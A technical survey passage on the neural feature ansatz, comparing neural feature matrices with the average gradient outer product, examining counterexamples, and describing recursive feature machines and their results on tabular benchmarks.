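The theorem also has a more basic limit. Boix-Adsera and colleagues describe it as a straightforward modification of the stationarity conditions, and it holds at every critical point, good or bad. For example, a deep linear network with all its weights at zero is at a critical point, and there the theorem reduces to 0 = 0. The loss gradients and hidden inputs on the right-hand side of the formula also depend on the weights, so the formula is a consistency condition on the finished network. One cannot use it to predict which features a network will learn without solving for the weights.

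### From the exact formula to the square root of the AGOP

If FACT is exact, why does the AGOP come so close to the NFM? Boix-Adsera and colleagues answer this for a kernel machine with one learned layer, where one can write both matrices out in full. The kernel is k(xᵀMz) with M = WᵀW, so it depends on two inputs only through the inner product of Wx and Wz. For a single output, the fitted function and its gradient are

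f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(xᵀMxⱼ) and ∇f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k′(xᵀMxⱼ) Mxⱼ.

Collect the numbers k′(xᵢᵀMxⱼ) in an n-by-n table S. For common choices of k, such as the exponential, the entry Sᵢⱼ is large when Wxᵢ and Wxⱼ are similar. Averaging the outer products of the gradients over the data gives

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢⱼ (S²)ᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ Mxᵢxⱼᵀ M.

For FACT one needs the residuals. In ridge regression with squared error and a penalty of nλ, the residual at example i is nλαᵢ, so the factor 1/(nλ) cancels. Multiplying FACT by M then gives

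FACT·M = Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ Mxᵢxⱼᵀ M.

The two sums differ only in the similarity factor, which is Sᵢⱼ in one and (S²)ᵢⱼ/n in the other. If these factors are proportional, the AGOP is proportional to FACT·M. At a fixed point M equals FACT, so FACT·M equals M² and the AGOP is proportional to M². M is therefore proportional to the square root of the AGOP, which is the ansatz with s = ½.

S and S² have the same roles here as Γ and Γ² had at the start of training, and the match is again exact if all nonzero eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are equal.

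Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the proportionality on addition modulo 61. They ran a recursive feature machine with FACT in place of the AGOP and compared the two similarity factors over pairs of examples at the last iteration. A linear fit gave R² = 0.987, so the proportionality explains the agreement well for one kernel machine on one task. The formulas don't carry over directly to a deep network, and the same researchers constructed data on which a trained network's NFM and AGOP are nearly uncorrelated.

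### Gradients of the loss in place of gradients of the output

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, had already derived the identity behind FACT, as a lemma in an appendix. Their main interest was in a different use of the loss gradients. They proposed that WᵀW is proportional to

G = (1/n) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ)(∇ₕℓᵢ)ᵀ,

which is the AGOP with gradients of the loss in place of gradients of the output. They call this relation the equivariant neural feature ansatz, or eNFA.

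Their argument for the change is that the AGOP depends on the units of the network's outputs. If a network computes (4x₁, x₂) and its second output is expressed in a unit ten times smaller, the output becomes (4x₁, 10x₂). If the loss then divides the second output by ten, training and the resulting weights are unchanged. But the AGOP changes from diag(16, 1) to diag(16, 100), which reverses the order of the two features, so no positive exponent can make both matrices fit the same NFM. The loss gradients don't depend on the units, so G stays the same.

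With one output and squared error, G is the AGOP with each example weighted by its squared residual. With several outputs, Ziyin and colleagues treat G as proportional to the AGOP when the loss gradients at the output are equally spread in all directions. They found this to be very nearly true at the end of training on standard classification tasks. The two versions should therefore perform alike on such tasks, as they did in all six settings of the table above, where the correlations of the square roots of G and the AGOP with the NFM differed by at most 0.01.

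The eNFA as Ziyin and colleagues state it has no exponent, so the square root is a change to it. In the worked example for FACT, the gradient of the loss is −(0.4x₁, 0.1x₂), so G is diag(0.16, 0.01). This is proportional to the AGOP, diag(16, 1), but the NFM is proportional to the square root of the AGOP. So the eNFA in its original form fails even in a small linear network at an exact critical point.

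The proportionality between the NFM and G is part of a larger proposal, the canonical representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, three matrices on the input side of a layer are proportional to one another: the NFM, G, and the average outer product of the layer's inputs, H = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ. On the output side, WWᵀ and the corresponding matrices of outputs and output gradients would also be proportional to one another. Each side has three pairs of matrices, which gives six relations in total.

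The proof considers training on one example at a time, where each step changes W by

ΔW = −η(qᵢhᵢᵀ + λW).

Ziyin and colleagues assume that the average of ΔW over the examples is zero and that WᵀW has also stopped changing on average. The product WᵀW changes by WᵀΔW + ΔWᵀW + ΔWᵀΔW, and the first two terms average to zero, so the average of ΔWᵀΔW must be zero too. They also assume that qᵢ has the same length for every example. Expanding the square and using the identity behind FACT then gives

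‖q‖² H = λ² WᵀW,

which is one of the six relations. In their interpretation, the noise in individual steps enlarges the weights and weight decay shrinks them, and the two effects balance. The other relations follow in a similar way, if one also assumes that H, G and their counterparts on the output side are stationary and that the layer's inputs all have the same length.

These assumptions are restrictive, because the average of ΔWᵀΔW can be zero only if every step is zero. In that case qᵢhᵢᵀ = −λW for every example, so W is one column times one row and all the layer's inputs lie along one line. If the assumptions hold exactly, the proof therefore covers only a layer that responds to a single direction, where the six relations hold automatically. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are hard to reconcile, since together they imply steps with no variance. They consider this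 conflict a main reason the relations fail in practice, especially in early layers.

The full hypothesis does not determine the exponent either. Ziyin and colleagues prove that if all six relations hold, each matrix is a multiple of a projection, so the layer amplifies some directions equally and discards the rest. A projection equals all of its positive powers, so every positive exponent s fits. If only one relation holds on each side, the matrices are powers of one another within a subspace, and the exponents depend on which two relations hold.

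The experiments by Ziyin and colleagues support the hypothesis best in late layers and under strong weight decay. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations in the last two layers passed 0.7 early in training and continued to rise. In a fully connected network, all six relations held closely under strong weight decay, but some held much better than others under weak decay. The theory predicts that, of the three relations on the input side, the one between the NFM and G should hold best under weak weight decay, and they report that it did. They rescaled every input and gradient vector to length one and subtracted the means before computing these correlations, because this gave the strongest alignment in pilot experiments. The scores are therefore somewhat favourable to the hypothesis and aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

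They also trained a transformer with six layers and 100 million parameters on web text, and compared the eigenvalues of two of the output-side matrices, one for the attention outputs and one for their gradients. The eigenvalues followed a power law in every layer, with an exponent of 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in the rest.

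## Networks that violate the ansatz

A correlation below 1 in a large trained network can have many causes, such as unfinished training or a badly chosen exponent. Networks small enough to solve by hand show that the ansatz can also fail when the network fits its target perfectly.

### Two neurons that are active together

Tansley and colleagues give the simplest example. The target is

f(x) = [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊,

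where [t]₊ is ReLU, and the inputs fall in each of the four quadrants with equal probability. Two hidden neurons compute this exactly with W = I and both output weights equal to 1, so the NFM is the identity. The first entry of the gradient is 1 when x₁ > 0 and zero otherwise, and the second depends on x₂ in the same way. (The paper prints these conditions as x₁ > 1 and x₂ > 1, but its averages are the ones for zero.) Each input is positive half the time, and both are positive a quarter of the time. The AGOP therefore has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it. Its eigenvalues are ¾ along (1, 1) and ¼ along (1, −1), whereas those of the NFM are equal, so no positive power of the AGOP fits.

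The ansatz fails for every choice of weights that gives the same function with two neurons. The function has kinks along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, so each neuron must respond to one input alone. This makes the NFM diagonal, and it stays diagonal if one rescales the weights, for example by doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its output weight. Every positive power of the AGOP, however, has nonzero off-diagonal entries.

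Those entries come from the inputs on which both neurons are active, where their contributions to the gradient are added before being squared. The NFM squares each neuron's weights separately and then sums them, so it has no cross terms between neurons. It also ignores the output weights. If the second output weight is −1, the NFM is still the identity, but the off-diagonal entries of the AGOP become −¼. The average of the two AGOPs is a multiple of the identity, which is why the theorem on random output weights, described earlier, could equate the NFM and the AGOP.

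The cosine similarity for this network is 0.894 at s = 1, 0.966 at s = ½ and 0.998 at s = 0.1. It approaches 1 as s goes to zero because the zeroth power of any invertible AGOP is the identity. Searching for the best exponent would therefore give an almost perfect score, even though the network violates the ansatz at every exponent.

The Pearson correlation is exactly 1 at every positive exponent. The AGOP here is ¼ of the identity plus ¼ in every entry, so subtracting the mean entry removes the whole discrepancy. For a sum of 100 ReLUs, each applied to its own independent input that is equally likely to be positive or negative, the cosine at s = 1 is only 0.20, but the Pearson correlation is still 1. Most measurements on large networks used Pearson correlation, which cannot detect this kind of mismatch.

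### Would a wider network satisfy it?

Tansley and colleagues point out that a wider network can compute the same function and satisfy the ansatz. They add a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and output weight zero. The NFM then has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, making it four times the AGOP. But this agreement depends on the third neuron's incoming weights, which have no effect on the network's output.

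Weight decay would remove that neuron. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its output weight, which is zero here, so only weight decay acts on the incoming weights, and they shrink exponentially. At a critical point with weight decay, any neuron with zero output weight therefore also has zero incoming weights.

The unused neuron might still persist by acquiring a small output weight. To check this, let a neuron's strength be the absolute value of its output weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. The squares of a neuron's weights add up to at least twice its strength. Each of the target's two kinks requires neurons of total strength at least 1 along the corresponding axis, so every exact fit has a sum of squared weights of at least 4. The two-neuron network reaches 4, while the network with the unused neuron has 6. A neuron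 that points in any other direction creates a kink that the target lacks, and another neuron has to cancel it, which raises the sum. The exact fit with the smallest sum therefore has the identity as its NFM at every width. Very weak weight decay favours this fit, but strong weight decay would prevent an exact fit and could change the result.

This makes the example hard to dismiss as an accident of using only two neurons. Its target and data are also quite ordinary. The example is special in that both output weights are positive, so the cross terms can't cancel as they might in a large network with output weights of both signs.

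Other failures disappear once one asks which weights training would choose. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, study a linear target, such as x₁, learned by a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms. From four neurons upward, infinitely many exact fits have neurons that point away from the relevant direction. For instance, one can write

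x₁ = ½(x₁ + 3x₂) + ½(x₁ − 3x₂)

and compute each bracket with a pair of opposite neurons. The NFM is then proportional to diag(1, 9), while the AGOP is diag(1, 0), and their cosine is 0.11. All the loss gradients are zero at this fit, so gradient descent without weight decay would never leave it.

But gradient descent from small initial weights doesn't reach this misaligned fit. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian inputs and one example per step, training turns every neuron close to x₁ or −x₁, even without weight decay. While the network's output is still tiny, the target pulls each neuron toward the direction set by the sign of its output weight, regardless of where the neuron currently points. In the resulting network the NFM and the AGOP are nearly proportional. A misaligned exact fit is therefore weak evidence against the ansatz unless training can reach it. The theorem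 covers only targets with a single relevant direction, so it doesn't apply to the sum of two ReLUs.

### Data concentrated at one point

Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a failure that does survive training. Their network squares its hidden values and learns the target

τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄

with τ small. With probability 1 − p the input is the single point (1, 1, 0, 0). Otherwise, each of the four inputs is 0, 1 or 2 at random.

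The gradient of the target is (τx₂, τx₁, x₄, x₃), which equals (τ, τ, 0, 0) at the common point. If p is small enough, the AGOP is therefore concentrated almost entirely on the first two inputs, although the target depends on them only weakly. The network must still learn x₃x₄ to fit the rare inputs, and this product needs much larger weights than τx₁x₂. A direction's contribution to the AGOP depends on its effect where the data lie, but the sum of squared weights includes the weights needed for every part of the function, even parts that the data rarely involve.

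Boix-Adsera and colleagues used τ = 0.02 and p = 0.00001. At these values, the diagonal entries of the target's AGOP are about 24 times as large for the first two inputs as for the last two. They also prove a formula for the smallest weights that compute a quadratic function xᵀQx, with Q symmetric. These weights use one neuron for each eigenvector of Q with a nonzero eigenvalue q, and the corresponding eigenvalue of the NFM is |q|^(2/3). For this target, the eigenvalues of Q are ±τ/2 for the first product and ±½ for the second, so the NFM's diagonal entries are about 14 times as large for the last two inputs as for the first two, the opposite of the AGOP's ordering.

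They trained a network with 10 hidden neurons for a million steps of Adam, with a weight decay of 0.00001. The AGOP's cosine similarity with the NFM was below 0.068, while the similarity for FACT, the exact formula for converged networks, was 0.994. Their theorem shows that for any exponent s > 0, τ, p and the weight decay can be chosen to make the AGOP's similarity arbitrarily close to zero for every set of weights that minimises the regularised loss. Smaller exponents require more extreme choices. At the values used in the experiment, the smallest weights that compute the target exactly would give a similarity of about 0.08 with s = 1 and 0.24 with s = ½.

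The formula for the smallest weights also shows that the data distribution alone causes the failure. The gradient of xᵀQx is 2Qx, so the AGOP is 4QΣQ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, Σ is the identity and the AGOP is 4Q². For each eigenvalue q of Q, the AGOP has eigenvalue 4q² and the NFM has eigenvalue |q|^(2/3), so the ansatz holds exactly with s = ⅓. Averaging the same network's gradients over such inputs instead of the training data would therefore make the ansatz hold.

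A dataset in which 99,999 of every 100,000 examples are identical is artificial, but many real datasets contain rare cases that a model must handle differently from the common ones. These datasets could cause a milder version of the same problem, in which the AGOP understates the directions that matter only for the rare cases.

### Examples that do not move the weights

The alignment-reversing dataset in *Feature learning as alignment* relies on a different imbalance in the data. If the network's initial output is zero, an example with label 0 has zero residual, so it doesn't affect the first change in the weights. But it counts as much as any other example in K, the output-side gradient covariance.

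The construction in *Feature learning as alignment* divides the data into two groups. The first has label 1 and strongly correlated Gaussian inputs. Let A be the sum of xxᵀ over this group. The second group has label 0, and its inputs are chosen so that the same sum is A⁻², which makes them vary most where the first group varies least. For the network that squares its hidden values, the previous formulas for the first change in the weights then give

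centred NFM ∝ A²,

centred AGOP ∝ A(A + A⁻²)A = A³ + I.

When the first group is small enough, A³ is negligible and the centred AGOP is close to the identity. The centred NFM still has a few very large eigenvalues, so the two matrices have low similarity. Increasing the first group's share of the data gradually restores the similarity.

Of the violations described here, this one provides the least evidence about trained networks. It concerns only the second derivatives of the two matrices at initialization. It also requires an exact inverse relation between the two groups and labels very close to zero in one of them. With labels of 1 and −1, both groups would change the weights from the first step.

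### Weights outside the target subspace

The most recent case involves ordinary data and an unusual optimiser, Muon, which replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with its polar factor. The polar factor has the same singular vectors as the gradient, but all its nonzero singular values are 1. Each step therefore moves the weights equally far along all the singular directions of the gradient, and its length doesn't shrink as the loss falls. In practice, Muon approximates the polar factor and adds momentum. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied the exact version without momentum.

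The target was a sum of ReLUs along perpendicular directions, as in the two-neuron example, but with 6 to 12 directions and 100 Gaussian inputs. The network had 50 hidden ReLU neurons with fixed, equal output weights. Kumar measured what fraction of the AGOP's trace lay in the subspace of relevant directions, and what fraction of the NFM's trace (the sum of squared weights) did. If the NFM were proportional to the AGOP, the two fractions would be equal.

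| Relevant directions | Share of AGOP | Share of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

These figures rule out the ansatz with s = 1 for all four networks. Kumar did not test other exponents, and a smaller one would narrow the gap. As a rough estimate, if the AGOP's eigenvalues were equal to one another within the relevant subspace, and likewise across the remaining directions that 50 neurons can span, the AGOP's square root would have a share of 0.51 to 0.56 in the subspace. That is close to the weights' share in the last network but well above it in the other three.

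The form of the update helps explain the extra weight. With 8 relevant directions and 50 neurons, a polar step puts only 8/50 of its squared length into the relevant subspace if its singular directions separate cleanly into relevant and irrelevant ones. Kumar measured 7.86/50 in one trained network. The irrelevant components add to the NFM, which sums their squares, but they may not appear in the AGOP. The network's gradient is proportional to the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, and these components can cancel in that sum.

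The optimiser had no weight decay to remove the unused weight, and the networks had not converged. Their loss alternated between two levels for thousands of steps. Projecting the hidden weights onto the network's leading AGOP directions and then refitting the output weights would typically have reduced the loss by a factor of 5 to 11. The result is a reason not to assume the ansatz for every optimiser, but it doesn't show that Muon as practitioners use it breaks the ansatz.

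### A matching AGOP and a good fit

Tansley and colleagues also give two examples to show that agreement between the model's AGOP and the target's is neither sufficient nor necessary for accurate predictions.

The first is f(x) = f*(x) + c, where f* is the target and c is a large constant. f and f* have identical gradients, and so identical AGOPs, but every prediction of f is wrong by c. This matters little in practice, because once a model has learned the right gradients, adjusting a single number corrects this error.

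The second example is more troublesome. Let the target be

f*(x) = (1/n) cos(n²x₁) + x₂,

with x₁ uniform between −π and π, and let the model be f(x) = x₂. With n = 10, the model's error is never more than 0.1. But the cosine term oscillates so fast that the target's mean squared slope along x₁ is 50, compared with 1 along x₂. The model's AGOP is diag(0, 1), the target's is diag(50, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.02. As n grows, the error and the similarity both go to zero.

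Few real targets contain such a ripple, but a model that has fitted noise might. If we swap the two functions, so that the target is x₂ and the model contains the ripple, the model's predictions are still within 0.1 of the target, but its AGOP ranks the irrelevant input x₁ far above x₂.

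## Recursive feature machines

The ansatz describes the weights that training produces. A recursive feature machine (RFM) builds the same relation into a learning algorithm. It fits a predictor, computes the predictor's AGOP, and uses that matrix as the feature matrix for the next fit. The predictor is usually a kernel machine, which does not learn features on its own.

### The algorithm

Radhakrishnan and colleagues use a Laplace kernel that measures distance through a matrix M,

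k_M(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖_M / L), with ‖x − z‖_M² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).

This is the ordinary Laplace kernel applied to M^(1/2)x and M^(1/2)z, so M is the NFM of a layer with weights M^(1/2). The following procedure takes n training inputs with labels y, a bandwidth L, a ridge λ and an exponent s.

1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Compute the table k_M(X, X) of similarities between all pairs of training points and solve (k_M(X, X) + λI)α = y. The predictor is f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k_M(x, xⱼ).
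3. Measure the error of f on validation data, which the fit did not use.
4. Compute the gradient of f at every training point and average the outer products.
5. Raise this AGOP to the power s, divide it by its largest entry, and make the result the new M.
6. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the M and α from the round with the lowest validation error.

With several outputs, α has one column per output, and Jacobians replace the gradients.

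The 2022 version has s = 1 and no division in step 5. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) includes the division. Without it, the scale of the labels would affect the kernel. For example, with s = 1, doubling every label doubles the gradients and quadruples M, which has the same effect on the next kernel as halving L.

For the Laplace kernel, the gradient in step 4 has an exact formula:

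∇f(x) = −(1/L) M Σⱼ αⱼ k_M(x, xⱼ) (x − xⱼ) / ‖x − xⱼ‖_M.

At a training point, the term that compares the point with itself is zero divided by zero, because the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak there. Beaglehole and colleagues leave this term out, which is reasonable because the slopes on opposite sides of the peak average to zero.

### Four points and two exponents

A four-point dataset shows what the exponent does. The points are the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), with x₁ as the label, and L = 10. In the first round, the slope of the predictor at each corner is 4.7 times as large along x₁ as along x₂. The predictor also slopes along x₂, which is irrelevant to the label, because moving toward the neighbour with the same label increases that neighbour's contribution to the prediction. The off-diagonal entries of the AGOP cancel over the four corners, and squaring the slopes makes the diagonal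 entry for x₁ 22 times the entry for x₂.

With s = 1, the new M therefore weights x₁ 22 times as heavily as x₂. The ratio is 94 after the second round and 311 after the third, and it continues to grow by a factor per round that approaches 2.7. With s = ½, the ratios after the first three rounds are 4.7, 5.8 and 6.2, and they settle near 6.3. The ridge does not affect these ratios, because here it only rescales α.

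The identity AGOP = WᵀKW explains the difference. With W = M^(1/2), it becomes M^(1/2)KM^(1/2), so at s = 1 each round multiplies the existing weights by the relative weights in K, and the differences compound over rounds. Taking the square root makes the weights more equal in every round. In this example s = 1 gives more accurate weights because x₂ is useless. On noisy data, the same compounding can eliminate a weak but useful direction.

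*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives s = ½ as the common choice. *xRFM* typically uses exponents of ¼ and ½, but these are for the matrix that multiplies the inputs, M^(1/2), so they correspond to s = ½ and s = 1.

### Other settings, and signs of instability

The bandwidth sets how far a training point's influence reaches. If it is very small, each point resembles only itself, and the remaining terms of the gradient are close to zero. The ridge limits how closely the predictor follows noise in the labels, which would otherwise add false slopes to the AGOP. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a bandwidth of 10 for all their Laplace kernels on 121 tabular datasets. They chose the ridge from five values between 0.001 and 10, and the number of rounds from one to five. Using more than ten rounds is unusual.

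The inputs need comparable scales because M starts as the identity. Changing a column from kilometres to metres would multiply the differences between its values by a thousand and make the column dominate the first kernel. *xRFM* therefore standardises every numerical column.

On datasets with fewer than 5,000 examples, Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tried keeping only the diagonal of M. A diagonal matrix has d numbers to estimate instead of about d²/2, so it is less noisy, but it cannot single out a sum or difference of two inputs. Another option is to subtract the mean gradient before taking outer products, but this can remove all of the signal. For example, a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so its centred AGOP is zero.

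The Laplace kernel is the usual choice for tabular data. For arithmetic tasks, researchers often use the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖_M²/L), or the quadratic kernel, (xᵀMz)². *K-Inverse-RFM* uses all three. The quadratic kernel is the most restrictive, since every predictor built from it is a quadratic function of the input.

Later rounds can be worse than earlier ones, because a badly fitted predictor has misleading gradients, which reshape the kernel for the next fit. Validation error that falls for a few rounds and then rises is a sign of this problem, so the algorithm keeps the best round rather than the last. Once a direction's weight reaches zero, it stays at zero. Zhu and colleagues analyse an update with a safeguard parameter, in which relevant directions gain weight and the others stay essentially unchanged.

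### Cost, and the meaning of "backpropagation-free"

Solving the linear system exactly for n examples takes on the order of n³ operations, so doubling the number of examples makes it take eight times as long. Computing all the gradients takes on the order of n²d + nd² operations, where d is the number of inputs, and taking a root of the AGOP takes d³. Memory is often the first limit. For 70,000 examples, the table of similarities has 4.9 billion entries and takes up 39 gigabytes in double precision. Beyond roughly this size, researchers use approximate solvers such as EigenPro, a form of stochastic gradient descent adapted to kernels. *DANCE* (2026), which uses RFMs to estimate the uncertainty of predictions, also describes training as fast below 70,000 examples.

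M becomes large when the inputs are images, and for the CelebA photographs it has 764 million entries. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a single round on these photographs and averaged at most 20,000 outer products.

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a neural network's loss with respect to each weight by applying the chain rule from the output back to the first layer. An RFM doesn't use backpropagation, because it obtains α from a linear system and M from a formula, without differentiating the loss with respect to M. The algorithm still uses gradients of the predictor with respect to its inputs.

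Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider this separation an advantage because, early in training, a network selects features using a predictor that is still poor, whereas an RFM finishes fitting the predictor before it updates the features. The drawback is that updating M need not decrease any stated objective. Boix-Adsera and colleagues argue that the update still approximates one designed to make the kernel machine's loss plus the squared weights small.

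### How closely the features match those of networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared RFMs with networks that had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, on 12 CelebA tasks such as detecting hats, moustaches or smiles. For each task, they correlated the top eigenvector of the RFM's matrix with that of the network's first-layer NFM. The correlation was 0.995 for hats, 0.997 for blonde hair and 0.999 for the other ten tasks.

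These figures are striking for two models that learn so differently, but they cover only one eigenvector per task and don't show whether the weaker features agree. The RFMs also ran for only one round, so the gradients of an ordinary Laplace kernel machine already contained the direction without any recursion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that these eigenvectors strongly resemble the images produced by Fisherfaces, a 1997 method that looks for linear combinations of pixels that separate labelled faces. Much of the agreement could arise because a direction of this kind is easy to find.

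Tasks with a known answer are more informative. In one, the inputs were 30 random signs and the label was the product of the first two. From 1,000 noisy examples, both an RFM and a network with one hidden layer learned to select those two inputs. A label-weighted mean cannot do this. In another task, the label was a degree-four polynomial in one linear combination of ten Gaussian inputs. The RFM's matrix came close to the true gradient outer product, but the network would have needed changes to its training to do so. The two methods can therefore learn different features from the same data.

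On SVHN, where an image may show several digits and the label is the central digit, both methods learned to concentrate on the centre. Feature learning raised test accuracy by about 10 percentage points over the fixed Laplace kernel.

### Images: learning from patches

A matrix that weights each pixel separately cannot capture a pattern that appears in different places in the image. In their work on convolutional networks, Beaglehole and colleagues therefore built an RFM that learns from patches. Its kernel compares the patches at each position in two images, using the same M each time, and averages the results. The update replaces M with the patch AGOP, the matrix used to test the ansatz in convolutional layers.

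Beaglehole and colleagues trained this convolutional RFM on SVHN with two kernels: the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network in the lazy regime, and a Laplace kernel on patches. In both cases the leading eigenvectors of M resembled edge detectors. The learned matrices also highlighted edges when applied to ImageNet photographs, although the training data had contained only house numbers. Edge detectors are the best-known features of the first layer of an image network, so it is significant that they appear without training a network.

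A single matrix M gives only one layer of features. A deep RFM learns its layers one after another. It improved on both the fixed convolutional kernel and the one-layer RFM on several image datasets. It also learned to pick out a local signal from a noisy background, a task on which fixed convolutional kernels do poorly. Deep RFMs come up again in the discussion of neural collapse.

### The first tabular results

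The strongest practical claim for RFMs concerned tabular data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran them on the 121 classification tasks of an earlier comparison of 179 methods, with these results:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37 | 17.8 |
| Laplace kernel, fixed | 83.76 | 28.5 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70 | 33.6 |
| Random forest | 81.96 | 33.5 |
| Neural network | 79.37 | 44.1 |

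The RFMs took 40 minutes on a server with two graphics processors, and the neural networks took 5 hours. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, had been the best of the original 179 methods.

The fixed Laplace kernel is the right baseline for judging feature learning because it is an RFM stopped before its first update. It beat the neural networks by 4.4 points. Learning M added 1.6 points, bringing the RFMs' lead to 6.0, and helped mostly on the larger datasets.

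Boix-Adsera and colleagues repeated the comparison on 120 of these datasets, adding an RFM that uses FACT, their exact formula for converged networks, in place of the AGOP. Its update sets M to the symmetric version of FACT. Average accuracy was 85.22 per cent with FACT, 85.10 with the AGOP and 83.71 with the fixed kernel. FACT has the better theoretical basis, but its 0.12-point lead over the AGOP is too small to favour either update on tabular accuracy.

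On sparse parity, where the label is the sign of a product of a few inputs, the FACT version found the relevant inputs but became unstable if it kept running after converging. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also tried geometrically averaging each new M with the previous one. This made the algorithm more stable on modular arithmetic but slightly lowered accuracy on the tabular data, to 84.99 per cent.

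A second benchmark in the 2022 paper was less favourable to RFMs. It included XGBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. In classification, RFMs were slightly ahead, averaging 83.84 per cent accuracy against 83.63. In regression, XGBoost had a better average R² (0.780 against 0.776) and a clearly better average rank (2.1 against 3.0). The paper's claim of state-of-the-art results therefore holds for classification but not for regression.

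The difference came mainly from tables with categorical columns, such as product types. Of the 18 regression tasks with such columns, XGBoost did best on 11 and RFMs on 3. Of the 23 without them, XGBoost and RFMs each did best on 10, although one of the RFMs' wins was on a task with no results for the other methods.

### Trees of kernel machines

*xRFM* addresses this weakness and the limit on dataset size. The original kernel depends only on Euclidean distance, so before M is learned, rotating the data doesn't change the kernel's values. But a column of a table usually has its own meaning, and decision trees benefit from considering columns one at a time. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore tune over kernels of the form exp(−‖x − z‖ₚ^q / L^q), where ‖·‖ₚ is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute coordinate differences. For p below 2, the result depends on the choice of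 axes. They also use tuning to choose between the full AGOP and only its diagonal.

For large datasets, xRFM first divides the data with a tree. It fits a kernel machine to a random subsample, takes the top eigenvector of the machine's AGOP, and splits all the data at the median along that direction. It splits each half again until no part has more than 60,000 examples, then trains a separate RFM on each part. Training time grows like n log n for n examples. The tree assigns each new input to one part, so the prediction for that input uses at most 60,000 training examples.

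The tree also lets xRFM learn different features in different parts of the data. Suppose the target depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single AGOP would mark all seven inputs as relevant. In a synthetic test of this kind, xRFM split on x₀ first and then found the three relevant inputs on each side.

However, the AGOP is not essential for choosing the splits. On seven large regression datasets, with predictions averaged over several parts of the tree, the average error was 0.344 with AGOP splits and 0.341 with splits chosen by a random-forest criterion. The two methods performed equally well in classification.

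On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets, xRFM ranked first of 32 methods in regression and third in classification. Its average rank over the 100 regression datasets was 4.7, against 6.6 for TabPFN-v2, 7.8 for CatBoost (another boosted-tree method), and 12.3 for a fixed Laplace kernel. The benchmark's code put TabPFN-v2 at a disadvantage by limiting it to 10,000 training examples to save memory. Beaglehole and colleagues also compared xRFM with boosted trees and neural networks on 17 larger datasets, with 70,000 to 500,000 examples each. xRFM came first on the regression tasks and second on the classification tasks.

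### Where they stand in late 2026

TabPFN-v2 is a tabular foundation model, a transformer pretrained on a very large number of mostly synthetic tables. It takes a new training table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. Tabular foundation models have improved quickly since the *xRFM* experiments.

The change is visible on TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced as the first continuously maintained tabular benchmark. It rates methods by Elo, the system used for chess players, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. In 2025, xRFM was among the top three for regression on a reduced version with 15 algorithms, and it predicted much faster than its closest rivals. By the end of October 2026, the full leaderboard had 99 entries. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report an overall rating of 1,626 for TabPFN-3,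 a successor of TabPFN-v2, and 1,676 for their own foundation model, which ranked only 11th. Foundation models also lead the regression rankings of BeyondArena, a newer suite of 142 datasets that includes tests on later time periods and unseen groups. Boosted trees remain competitive on many kinds of table.

xRFM's first place in regression thus belongs to a comparison with an earlier generation of foundation models. It remains a strong method among those that one fits separately to each dataset, and it needs no pretraining.

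It also provides an AGOP that users can inspect. For California house prices, the largest diagonal entry was for longitude, which fits the high prices near the coast. For New York taxi tips, the pickup location mattered in one part of the tree and much less in another. These matrices show what the fitted model responds to, which may not be what causes a price or a tip.

Much current work uses RFMs for purposes other than tabular prediction. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists monitoring and steering AI models, studying feature learning, and speeding up optimisation. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) includes RFMs in a study of how well kernel methods withstand inputs altered to cause errors.

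## What recursive feature machines provably learn

A recursive feature machine (RFM) repeatedly updates its feature matrix M. For linear predictors, we know exactly where this process ends up. For kernel machines, the theorems cover the first fit and, in a simplified version of the algorithm, the later rounds.

### Filling in a low-rank matrix

If a 2-by-2 matrix of rank one has a missing entry and the other three are 1, the missing entry must also be 1, because the rows are proportional. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use a linear RFM to fill in missing entries of low-rank matrices like this one. The predictor is a matrix Z of estimated entries. They treat its rows like the patches of an image, which makes the AGOP proportional to ZᵀZ. Each round finds the Z that minimizes tr(ZM⁻¹Zᵀ) while matching the known entries, then sets M = (ZᵀZ)ˢ.

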